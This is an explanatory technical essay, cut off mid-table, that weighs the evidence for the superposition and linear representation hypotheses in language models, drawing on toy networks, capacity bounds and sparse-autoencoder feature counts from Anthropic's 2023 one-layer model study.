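# Superposition and Linear Representation in Language Models: The Evidence from Feature Counts, Activation Strength, Logit Weights and Interference Weights

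## The two hypotheses and the four observations

The linear representation hypothesis and the superposition hypothesis are conjectures about how neural networks store information. The first is that a network records each property of its input, such as "this text is in Arabic script", as a direction in the space of its internal activity. The second is that it records more of these properties than that space has dimensions. Much of mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks through their internal parts, relies on both, but neither is an established fact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes linearity as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and superposition in large language models as still a hypothesis.

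In *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic analyzed a very small language model and became more confident in both the superposition and linear representation hypotheses. They cited four observations: the number of interpretable features they had found, the way a feature's activation tracked intensity or confidence, the mostly sensible effects of features on the model's predictions, and leftover connections they called interference weights. How strongly these observations support the hypotheses depends on exactly what the hypotheses claim and how the researchers found the features.

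### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary for how likely it is to come next. For each token of the text, each layer of the model receives a list of numbers, transforms it and passes on a new list. The list that one layer produces for one token is an activation vector, and the number of entries in it is the number of dimensions of that layer's activation space. One can draw a two-dimensional vector as an arrow on paper, and lengths, angles and sums work the same way in 512 dimensions, even though one can't draw them.

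Some layers apply a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the list separately. The usual example is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Researchers tend to reserve the word "neuron" for these entries.

Some neurons respond to only one thing. The image classifier InceptionV1, for example, has neurons that detect curves. Others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One InceptionV1 neuron responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. In the language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to request a page from a server) and Korean text. Seeing this neuron fire reveals little about the input, because any of the four could have caused it.

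### Directions that add and scale

One response is to give up the single neuron as the unit and look for combinations of neurons instead. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if the activation vector has the form

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is the strength of that feature on the current token. A feature here means a property of the input that the network represents.

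The formula combines three claims. First, each feature has its own direction, which is the same on every input. Second, features add. If a passage is in Arabic script and also lists prices, the activation vector contains the sum of the vectors for Arabic script and for prices, and neither changes the other. Third, a feature's strength determines the length of its vector, so a feature twice as strong contributes a vector twice as long in the same direction.

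Some of these claims could be true while others are false. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, who worked on the 2022 paper, acknowledged that its definition had conflated two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which covers addition and scaling. He thinks linear behaviour matters more, because most interpretability work could adapt if some features needed several dimensions, whereas a failure of addition or scaling would reopen basic questions such as how to think about a network's weights. Others use the term "linear representation" even more loosely. In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Victor Veitch counts at least three distinct things that people have studied under that name.

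The linear representation hypothesis requires only the final step, from feature strengths to activation vector, to be linear. Working out that a text is sarcastic may take many nonlinear steps before that. The hypothesis also doesn't imply that people can understand the features. Lewis Smith, in the discussion of his essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, treats interpretability as a logically independent assumption. The hypothesis has a strong form, in which every concept has a direction, and a weak form, in which only some do.

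### More features than dimensions

A 512-dimensional space has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions. A network with 512 features or fewer can give each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others. Projecting the activation vector onto a feature's direction then gives that feature's strength. With 5,000 features, some of the directions have to overlap.

Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks accept the overlap and keep it small, with directions that are almost perpendicular. The cost shows up when a later part of the network reads a feature back. For directions of length one, projecting x onto dᵢ gives

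x · dᵢ = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ (dⱼ · dᵢ), summed over all other features j

The sum on the right is interference. Suppose the directions for Korean text and academic citations have an inner product of 0.1, and the Korean feature is active with strength 6 on the current token. The reading for citations is then 0.6, even though the text contains no citation.

How much these false readings harm a network depends on how often they occur. Most properties of text are sparse, meaning that each holds for a small share of tokens, so two given features seldom occur together and false readings are rare. A ReLU with a suitable negative offset can also set small readings to zero. Elhage and colleagues found that superposition arose in toy networks trained on artificial data once features were sparse enough, though they thought it very unclear how far this result applies to real networks.

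### Two hypotheses, and a symptom that fits neither alone

Either hypothesis could be true without the other. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) shows this with codes for coloured shapes, borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. One code has a neuron for each colour and each shape, so a green square is the green neuron plus the square neuron. This code is linear and has no superposition, since every feature has its own dimension. Another code has only four neurons, each on or off, and assigns one of the sixteen possible patterns to each coloured shape. It can represent far more objects than it has neurons, but addition fails because the patterns 0001 and 0010 add up to 0011, which already stands for something else. A weighted sum of the neurons also cannot pick out most of the colours or shapes, so a later layer would have to decode them nonlinearly.

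The four-neuron code counts as superposition only in the minimal sense that it has more features than dimensions. In the fuller version of superposition, features have almost perpendicular directions, and the idea of a feature direction comes from the linear representation hypothesis. Evidence for the fuller version is therefore partly evidence for linearity too, but evidence for linearity may have no bearing on superposition.

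Superposition leads us to expect polysemantic neurons, because 5,000 feature directions cannot all lie along 512 neuron axes, but neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose each of two features lies along its own neuron, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and we rotate both directions by 45 degrees, to roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). One neuron now carries 0.71f₁ − 0.71f₂ and the other 0.71f₁ + 0.71f₂, so each responds to both features. There is no superposition, because the two features fit in two dimensions, their directions are still perpendicular, and rotating back restores the original code exactly. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use this case to explain why they define superposition by the overlap of feature directions rather than by neuron responses.

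The rotation is harmless only where no function acts on each neuron separately. A ReLU does, so the axes matter in a ReLU layer, and there is some pressure on features to line up with them. But neurons in such layers can also become polysemantic for another reason. Bricken and colleagues had earlier tried to eliminate superposition through training, even using models in which only one neuron fires at a time, and found that the neurons were still polysemantic.

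They explain it with a model that has one neuron and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, which never occur together and which each predict a different next token. The neuron either fires or stays silent. If it fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for either A or B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training reduces the loss, so it favours the neuron that mixes A with B, although the example has no overlapping directions. Barez and colleagues cite a related 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues, who showed that polysemantic neurons can arise in networks with no more features than neurons.

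Superposition would produce the neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean, but so would other mechanisms. A test of superposition therefore has to examine the directions themselves.

### From word vectors to dictionaries

The idea of meaningful directions is older than current language models. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that adding and subtracting the vectors a network had learned for words could give meaningful results. For example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Arora and colleagues later broke the vectors of ambiguous words into sparse sums, with a separate component for each sense of the word. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) credits the idea that networks encode information as sums of feature vectors to these two groups and to Olah and colleagues in 2020. Li and colleagues reported an apparent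 counterexample, a network trained on the board game Othello that did not seem to store the state of the board along directions. Nanda and colleagues found that it did when they described the squares differently, as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent. Elhage and colleagues gave both hypotheses roughly their present form in 2022, and listed dictionary learning, an older technique for writing data as sparse sums, among the ways to find features hidden by superposition. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic then pursued dictionary learning in parallel with Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, who published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023).

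### The sparse autoencoder

Both groups used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the activation vectors of a larger one from a few directions at a time. In the version of Bricken and colleagues the reconstruction is

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a fixed offset, each dᵢ is a learned direction of length one, and fᵢ(x) is the activation strength of entry i on the vector x. The full set of directions is the dictionary. An entry together with its activation strength is a learned feature, and it is worth keeping the adjective, because a learned feature may or may not correspond to a feature of the network.

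The activation strengths come from the encoder:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)ᵢ

That is, the encoder subtracts the offset, takes a weighted sum of the entries of x for each learned feature (the weights are the rows of the matrix Wₑ), adds a bias, and sets anything negative to zero. Training adjusts the encoder, the biases and the directions together so as to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large number of activation vectors. Writing x̂ for the rebuilt vector:

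loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ(x)|

The squared error shrinks as the reconstruction improves. The other term, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activation strength and pushes the autoencoder towards explanations in which most entries are exactly zero. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. The directions need a fixed length because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, training could otherwise lower the penalty just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

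Finding 4,096 activation strengths from 512 numbers means solving for more unknowns than there are equations, so infinitely many answers fit without a further condition, which here is sparsity. Even with that condition, the exact problem is NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method solves it efficiently in general. The encoder only approximates a solution, using one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. Bricken and colleagues considered this weakness an advantage, because a stronger method might find features in the activations that the model itself cannot read, while a sparse autoencoder has about the same power as the model's own layers.

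They also let the encoder's weights differ from the dictionary directions. Where several learned features had similar directions, training tilted the corresponding encoder weights further apart, which reduces the cross-talk between them. (Cunningham and colleagues tied the two together.)

Neither term of the loss measures whether people can interpret a learned feature, and the autoencoder is not given the model's predictions. If learned features turn out to be interpretable, or to have sensible effects on the output, the autoencoder was not trained to produce those properties. But the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary in advance, and an autoencoder with room for 100,000 directions can return a great many of them whatever the network contains. The number of directions alone is therefore not evidence for superposition.

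### A model with one layer

The 2023 experiments used a transformer, the standard design for language models, that was about as small as one can be. It has one attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, followed by one MLP (multilayer perceptron) block of 512 neurons with a ReLU. The residual stream, which carries information between the blocks, is 128 numbers wide. Bricken and colleagues trained the model on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. This was far more than such a small model needs, but they suspected that long training might yield cleaner representations. They also trained a second copy from a different random starting point to check whether the same features appeared in both.

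To train the autoencoders, they ran the model on 40 million passages and saved the activations of the 512 neurons at 250 tokens from each, for a total of 10 billion activation vectors. They trained on just over 8 billion of these vectors, using each one once. The dictionaries ranged from 512 learned features (one per neuron) to 131,072 (256 per neuron). Most of the detailed analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 features.

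A single-layer model takes little compute to train and presumably has a modest number of features. The effect of a feature on its predictions is also easy to calculate, because almost all the steps between the MLP neurons and the output are linear. This linearity is also the model's main weakness as a test case. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge in a note that it makes linear features more likely here and the results less likely to carry over to deeper models. They cite the work on multilayer models as reassurance. Cunningham and colleagues applied the same kind of autoencoder mainly to Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small multilayer models, and found learned features that were on average more interpretable than neurons by an automated score. But the advantage shrank with depth and had almost disappeared by the last layer.

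### Four observations and a standard for them

The four-part claim comes near the end of the 2023 paper, in a discussion of how the experiments had changed the team's picture of superposition. They had pictured feature directions as spread out evenly, but now saw them clump into groups of related features. They were no longer sure that every feature is one-dimensional, but they had become more confident that "some version" of each hypothesis is true. After listing the four observations, they concluded that "all of these observations are what you would expect from superposition."

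The observations bear on different parts of the two hypotheses. The number of interpretable features bears most directly on superposition. If people can make sense of many more learned features than there are neurons, the layer seems to hold more features than dimensions. The observation that activation strength behaves like intensity or confidence bears on the claim that a vector's length represents a feature's strength. Logit weights bear on whether the model uses the feature directions. A logit is the score the model gives a possible next token before converting scores into probabilities, and a logit weight is how much one unit of a learned feature's activation raises or lowers a token's logit by the direct path. For example, a learned feature for Arabic script should raise the logits of Arabic characters. Interference weights are the part of such connections that exists because features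 overlap and that does nothing useful for the model. If they are real, they are evidence of that overlap.

Claims about a feature also vary in strength, and Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels. The weakest is that some decoder can extract a little information about the feature from the activations. The next four are, in order, that a stated kind of decoder can read the feature accurately, that its actual direction has been recovered, that the reconstruction can replace the activations without changing the model's behaviour, and that intervening on the feature controls that behaviour. The strongest is that the account predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. A learned feature that people can describe in words may support only the weaker claims, because a network does not necessarily use everything that can be read from it.

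That an observation is what one would expect from superposition is only half of what one needs to know. Evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that it would be less likely if the hypothesis were false, and the measure of this is the likelihood ratio:

P(observation, if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(observation, if the hypothesis is false)

Someone who gives a hypothesis a 50 per cent chance of being true should raise that to about 53 per cent after an observation that has a probability of 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.8 if it is false. If the second probability were 0.1, they should raise it to 90 per cent. In both cases the observation is likely if the hypothesis is true.

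Nobody can put precise numbers on these probabilities for a real language model, but one can consider ways the hypotheses could be false and check whether the observation would still appear. The layer might contain no more features than dimensions, which a large dictionary then splits ever more finely because it has more entries than features. The learned features might reflect patterns in the text that almost any network would pass along, trained or not. Or directions might add and scale only roughly, over the range the experiments covered. An observation can be strong evidence against one of these possibilities and no evidence against another.

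The four observations are not independent. They come from the same small model and the same method, so a flaw in the autoencoder could produce several of them at once. Multiplying their likelihood ratios as if they came from separate experiments would therefore overstate the evidence.

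## How more features than dimensions can fit: toy networks and capacity limits

### Five features in a plane

Superposition is easiest to see with five features in two dimensions. Each feature's direction is an arrow of length one. The five arrows start at the same point, 72 degrees apart, so their tips form a regular pentagon. The overlap between two features is the inner product of their arrows, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is cos 72°, or about 0.31, for neighbours and cos 144°, or about −0.81, for arrows two steps apart.

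If feature 1 is active with strength 1 and the others are inactive, the activation vector is simply the first arrow. Projecting it onto the five directions gives

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

when the correct answer is 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. A ReLU turns both negative readings into zeros. The two false readings of 0.31 survive it, but a bias of −0.31 removes them as well. Unfortunately it also lowers the correct reading to 0.69. Lengthening all five arrows by a fifth and using a bias of about −0.45 brings that reading back to 1, but a feature with strength 0.5 then reads only 0.28. The error hasn't gone away. It now falls on weak activations.

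Leaving the bias aside, when features 1 and 2 are both fully active, each has a reading of 1 + 0.31 = 1.31. The other three have negative readings, which the ReLU removes, so the output shows the right features but their values are too high. The result is worse when features 1 and 3 are active. Each has a reading of only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while feature 2, which is inactive, has a reading of 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62.

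Sparsity keeps such combinations rare. If each of the five features is active on 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only 2.3 per cent of inputs. Giving two features perpendicular directions and dropping the other three would lose information on 14 per cent of inputs, those where at least one of the dropped features is active. But if each feature were active on half of inputs, two or more would be active together on 81 per cent of them, and the pentagon would represent the features poorly.

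### The toy network

Elhage and colleagues showed that training alone can produce such codes. Their artificial inputs are lists of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

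Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, and Wᵀ reads the features back along the same directions. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the inner product of directions i and j, so the entries off the diagonal are the interference. (Later work treats these entries as a model of the weights in a real network, and they also make the toy network easier to mislead with small changes to its input.) Training minimises the average of

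Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, which the experimenters choose.

With five features in two dimensions, all equally important and each active 5 per cent of the time, the network learned the regular pentagon, with slightly lengthened arrows and a slight negative bias. Another experiment used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 30 per cent less important than the one before. When all the features were active all the time, the network gave the five most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them. The less important features shared dimensions first, in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions. With further sparsity, the most important features shared dimensions too, and the arrangements became more complex. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved in much the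 same way.

Without the ReLU, the network keeps only the five most important features, however sparse the features are. Two equally important features sharing one dimension, at +1 and −1, show why. When only feature 1 is active, with strength x₁, the readings are x₁ and −x₁, and the ReLU turns them into the correct values, x₁ and 0. Errors occur only when both features are active. If each is active with probability p, the average squared error is p²/3, compared with p/3 if the network drops one feature. At p = 0.05, sharing the dimension therefore makes the error twenty times smaller.

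Without the ReLU, the false reading −x₁ remains every time feature 1 occurs. The error is then 2p/3, twice the error from dropping a feature. Shorter arrows can reduce it to about p/3, but not below the error from dropping a feature. More generally, a linear network does best by keeping the principal components of its data, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. For independent features of unequal importance, these are the most important features.

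When a toy model had to fit 400 identical features into 30 dimensions, the share of a dimension that each feature received clustered at simple fractions, such as a half for opposite pairs, two thirds for triangles and two fifths for pentagons. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that this neat geometry was partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

At larger scale the picture is more statistical. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the same kind of network on 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, of which 50 were active on average. Narrow networks gave some features a vector of ordinary length and left others with almost none, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. Above a critical width (the width is the number of dimensions), every feature had a vector. The critical width grows roughly in proportion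 to

E ln(n/E)

where E is the average number of active features. Here that is 50 × ln 200, or about 265, up to a constant factor. Even the networks below the critical width represented more features than they had dimensions. When some features occurred more often than others, the frequent ones were more likely to have a vector. A real layer could therefore be in superposition and still have no direction for many of the rarer properties of text.

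### How many directions fit

Two dimensions have room for very few arrows that are even roughly perpendicular, but high-dimensional spaces have far more room. One way to see this is to fill vectors of d entries with random signs, each entry being +1/√d or −1/√d. Every such vector has length one. The overlap between two of them is larger than μ, in either direction, with probability at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2). Counting the pairs among m vectors then shows that a set with all overlaps below μ exists for any m up to about

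exp(dμ²/4)

For 4,096 dimensions and overlaps below 0.1, that is about 28,000 vectors. Doubling the number of dimensions squares this figure, to nearly 800 million.

The formula guarantees far fewer vectors for small layers. With 512 dimensions, the number of neurons in the layer that Bricken and colleagues studied, it guarantees fewer than four vectors with overlaps below 0.1. The true maximum is at least 512, since that many perpendicular directions always exist, but the formula guarantees 100,000 only if overlaps can reach 0.3.

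Even when each pair of features overlaps only slightly, the errors can add up if many features are active at once. Ten false readings of 0.1, for example, can add up to 1. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, therefore separate linear representation from linear accessibility, two properties that researchers often treat as the same. Linear accessibility means that a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries can recover each feature's strength.

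Suppose that at most k of the m features are active at once, with strengths between −1 and 1, and that every reading must be within ε of the truth for every possible combination of active features. The number of dimensions d needed depends on how one reads the features:

| How one reads the features | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear decoding (exact recovery) | O(k log(m/k)) are enough |
| Linear decoding | O(k² log m) are enough |
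| Linear decoding | Ω((k²/log k) · log(m/k)) are necessary |

O means "at most a constant times" and Ω means "at least a constant times". For linear decoding, the constant depends on ε. The nonlinear decoder searches for the combination of features that adds up to the observed vector with the smallest total strength. Linear decoding needs more dimensions because, in the worst case, the errors that all k active features add to a reading have the same sign. Keeping the total error below ε then requires each overlap to be below ε/k, and the number of dimensions needed for overlaps of size μ grows as 1/μ².

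In a layer of 4,096 dimensions, ε = 0.5 is enough to tell an absent feature from one at full strength. With five active features, every overlap must be below 0.1, and the random construction guarantees space for about 28,000 features, or nearly seven per dimension. With ten, the overlaps must be below 0.05, and the construction guarantees only 13, which is useless because 4,096 perpendicular directions are available. These figures depend on the constants in the proof and are not upper limits, since a better arrangement might fit more features. But the lower bound in the table confirms the roughly quadratic growth with k. Garg and colleagues also prove that adding a bias and a ReLU to the reader does not substantially change it.

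Few inputs are worst cases, however. If the directions are random, some of the overlaps are positive and others negative, and they largely cancel out. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, considers a fixed set of k active features and allows the readout to fail with probability δ. If there is no other noise, it is then enough that

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

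which grows only in proportion to k. With 4,096 dimensions, 28,000 features, ε = 0.5 and a failure probability of 1 per cent, this allows 32 active features where the worst-case guarantee allowed five. The price is the assumption that feature directions are uniformly random and independent of the strengths. Vompa calls the connection with real language models speculative.

Together, these results show that a layer can have room for so many features, but not that training finds such arrangements or that a model uses them. Garg and colleagues point out that the next layer computes only one weighted sum per neuron, so it can't simply extract every stored feature separately.

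Their analysis also affects how to measure interference, because the vector that reads a feature back can differ from the vector that writes it. Two features written at 45 degrees to each other overlap heavily, but each can be read perfectly with a vector perpendicular to the other's writing direction. To keep interference low, each feature's reading vector must overlap little with the other features' writing vectors. In the sparse autoencoders of Bricken and colleagues, the encoder weights roughly correspond to reading vectors and the dictionary directions to writing vectors, so overlaps between dictionary directions don't by themselves determine the size of the interference.

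### When features occur together

Most of these results assume that features occur independently, but features in text don't. Elhage and colleagues tested some simple correlations between features and found that their networks tended to give features that occur together perpendicular directions, or similar directions if there was too little room. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

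Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, replaced the artificial correlations with those of real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common function words. They cut the collection into chunks of twenty lines or paragraphs and turned each chunk into a list of 10,000 ones and zeros showing which words it contained. They trained a toy network with a ReLU to compress each list and rebuild it. This setup has the advantage that the true features, the words, are known.

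In these networks, overlap between word vectors was often useful. The vectors for "December" and "Christmas" overlapped, so "December" added to the reading for "Christmas" when both words were in a chunk. When a chunk mentioned all twelve months, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled out. The word "Beatles" was too rare to get a nearly independent dimension. The network could barely reconstruct it from a list containing only that word, but did much better on real chunks. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the held-out chunks containing "Beatles". When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false reading for "Beatles".

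Words with related meanings, such as proper names, verbs and sports terms, also formed clusters. The clusters were distinct in a network with 200 dimensions and weaker in one with 800, but they returned when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights often used to train language models. The researchers explain this by the total squared length of the feature vectors. If the network filters out interference with a ReLU, each vector needs a length of about one, so the total is about the number of features. The total can be as small as the number of dimensions if the network instead relies on correlations in the data, so a tight bottleneck or a penalty on weights favours clusters.

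This is a plausible explanation for the clumps that Bricken and colleagues found. But a theory that allows both evenly spread and clustered directions rules out less, so the arrangement of directions is weaker evidence for it. It is also unclear what the network has stored, because a reading for "Beatles" that depends on the neighbouring words is partly a guess. Such a guess should do badly on unusual combinations, such as Vompa's example, "Christmas in July". The experiment is also deliberately simple, since its features are words and the same weights encode and decode them.

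### Overlaps in real output matrices

In real language models, researchers can count the vectors in the output matrix without a sparse autoencoder. The matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's logit is the inner product of its vector with the model's final activation vector. Vocabularies often have more than 50,000 tokens, while the activation vectors have at most a few thousand entries, so some of the token vectors must overlap.

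*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) measured the overlaps between token vectors in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. With every vector scaled to length one, the average squared overlap was roughly one divided by the width. For a width of 4,096, that means a typical overlap of about 0.016. Every token had a nonzero vector and there were far more tokens than dimensions, so the paper concluded that the models are in strong superposition.

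That conclusion follows almost by definition if we count tokens as features. The size of the overlaps adds little. For n unit vectors in m dimensions, the average squared overlap can't be less than (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). With 50,000 tokens and a width of 768, this minimum is 0.00128, while random vectors give 1/768, or 0.00130. The measured pattern suggests that the token vectors aren't all bunched together, but we can hardly use it to distinguish a careful arrangement from a random one. The data were also noisy enough that Liu and colleagues did not fit a line to them. Moreover, the tokenizer fixes the list of tokens before training, so the output matrix doesn't show how many features the model has learned to represent in its inner layers.

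Liu and colleagues' other result is a better test because it could have come out differently. In toy networks with strong superposition, the part of the loss that comes from overlapping vectors was inversely proportional to the width for a wide range of feature frequencies. They then fitted the losses of real models on four datasets and found that the part depending on model size was inversely proportional to the width raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. Wider models in these families are usually deeper too, so the agreement is less striking than it would be if only the width changed. The fit also has 18 free parameters, mostly a separate constant for each pairing of model family and dataset. Liu and colleagues also cite an earlier theory in which the loss is inversely proportional to the width because many parameters perform the same function with independent noise.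 They think this theory applies mainly to networks with more parameters than necessary.

### Predictions for the four observations

If the features of text are sparse enough, the 512-neuron layer that Bricken and colleagues studied should contain more than 512 of them. The theory doesn't predict how many more, because capacity depends on how many features are active at once and how much error the model can tolerate, and nobody knows either number in advance. It does suggest that the rare features should be the ones missing. If a careful search found only 300 features, that would count against superposition in that layer, though not necessarily against linear representation.

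If real models work like the toy networks, high activations should be more trustworthy than low ones. In the pentagon, a single unrelated feature can cause a false reading of 0.31 but never one of 1, so weak activations should contain most of the mistakes. Correlated features complicate this. "Beatles" is either in a chunk or not, but its reading rises with the number of related words nearby, so the reading would behave like a degree of confidence. The toy networks can't show that a feature's strength sets the length of its vector in real models, because the equation h = Wx builds that in.

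A feature's logit weights should be large for the tokens it helps to predict and small, but rarely zero, for all the others. In the model of Bricken and colleagues, a feature affects the logits through a residual stream with only 128 dimensions, where two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√128, or 0.09. These accidental overlaps should produce the small weights. Only the small weights are a sign of superposition, since a model with one dimension per feature would also need the large ones.

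The background should also appear in the connections between features, as many small interference weights. These weights should be largest between features that rarely occur together, because overlap there does the model little harm. Overlap between related features may help the model, as it does for "December" and "Christmas", so identifying an interference weight requires finding out whether the model would perform better without it.

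## Counting interpretable features in a 512-neuron layer

### From 4,096 learned features to a count

The first of the four observations is based on one dictionary and a sample of human ratings. Bricken and colleagues started with a dictionary of 4,096 learned features. They removed 168 dead features, which were active on none of 100 million examples, and another 292 that were active on fewer than one example in a million. They could interpret almost none of these 292, which seemed to be artifacts of the autoencoder's training. This left 3,636 learned features, about seven per neuron.

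Very rare learned features can also be near copies of one another. Neel Nanda replicated Bricken and colleagues' work on a different one-layer model and described the results in a comment published with their paper. More than half of his learned features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all of these rare features had nearly the same encoder weights, and on one input 95 per cent of them fired together.

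Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, scored a random sample of the 3,636 learned features and of the neurons, without knowing which were which. He interpreted each one from the text that activated it and the tokens it made more likely. He then gave up to 3 points for his confidence in the interpretation, 5 for how well the strongly activating tokens fitted it, 3 for how well the promoted tokens fitted it and 3 for how specific it was, for a maximum of 14. Because many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning if one looks only at their strongest activations, the team divided each feature's or neuron's range of activation strengths into 11 intervals, and Jermyn scored intervals separately. He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which means that he couldn't form a hypothesis about the typical neuron.

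These are one author's subjective ratings, and the blinding may have been imperfect, since learned features probably look different from neurons to someone who has seen many of both. In an automated check, Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation of each feature or neuron from examples, then used only that explanation to predict activation strengths on 540 tokens of other text. Its predictions were significantly better for learned features than for neurons, which agrees with the ratings.

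Only about one in seven of the 3,636 learned features has to be interpretable for the count to exceed 512. The ratings suggest a much higher share, so the small sample isn't the main weakness of the argument. It is less clear that interpretable dictionary entries correspond one-to-one with features of the network.

A long list of interpretable features would also mean little if it left out most of what the layer does. To check this, the researchers first set the layer's activations to zero and recorded how much worse the model's predictions became. Replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction did only 21 per cent as much damage, so by this measure the dictionary recovered 79 per cent of the layer's contribution. Their largest dictionary, with 131,072 learned features, recovered 94.5 per cent. They advised caution about both numbers because they expect a long tail in which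 each further gain takes more and more features. The percentages also include the contribution of learned features that nobody can interpret. And they can't show that there are more features than neurons, since a "dictionary" of the 512 neurons themselves would recover 100 per cent.

### Learned features that are not neurons

A learned feature for Arabic script shows that dictionary learning did more than pick out unusually clear neurons. Arabic script makes up only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which this feature is active. Bricken and colleagues searched the top 20 examples of every neuron and found only one that contained Arabic. The feature's direction involves many neurons. Its coefficients are at least 0.1 in magnitude for 27 of them, and the three largest are negative. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture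 of non-English languages and is also the best match for a learned Hebrew feature. In Nanda's replication, only 8 per cent of learned features could be explained well by ten neurons or fewer.

All of this would also fit a code without superposition, in which perpendicular feature directions are rotated away from the neuron axes. A random direction in 512 dimensions has about 12 coefficients with magnitude at least 0.1, so we can't tell from 27 such coefficients whether feature directions overlap. The ReLU makes an exact rotation of this kind less likely, but the tests on the Arabic feature don't exclude an approximate one. Inferring superposition from these learned features requires counting them.

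If the layer has more than 512 distinct features, each with its own direction, then some of the directions must overlap. This inference is valid, but the way learned features change as the dictionary grows gives some reason to doubt that the features are distinct.

### One base64 feature, then three, then many

Base64 encodes binary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Bricken and colleagues found one base64 feature in the dictionary with 512 learned features, and it seemed to fire on every token of such strings. They found three in the dictionary with 4,096 features and many more in the one with 16,384. They call this feature splitting, where a larger dictionary replaces one learned feature with several narrower ones.

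Together, the three base64 features fire on roughly the same tokens as the original one. One fires mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. These two predict largely the same next tokens, except that the digit feature predicts further digits much less strongly. The researchers traced this to the tokenizer, which would have merged two adjacent digits into one token, so a single-digit token is evidence that no digit follows. The third feature fires on base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. It puzzled the researchers until they noticed how strongly it responded to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces.

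So at least some splits pick out real differences in the input that nobody had thought to look for. Other splits are harder to judge. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred learned features that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as mathematics or physics. "The in physics" could be a single feature of the network or a combination of two features, "the" and "physics".

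A small example shows why this matters for the count. Suppose a layer represents 33 features along 33 perpendicular directions, so there is no superposition at all, and that exactly two of them are active on each token, both with strength 1. The activation vector is then dᵢ + dⱼ. There are 33 × 32 ÷ 2 = 528 possible pairs, and two dictionaries can rebuild every vector exactly:

| | Dictionary of single features | Dictionary of pairs |
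|---|---|---|
| Learned features | 33 | 528 |
| Active on each token | 2 | 1 |
| Direction | dᵢ | (dᵢ + dⱼ)/√2 |
| Strength when active | 1 | √2 |
| Total activation strength | 2 | 1.41 |

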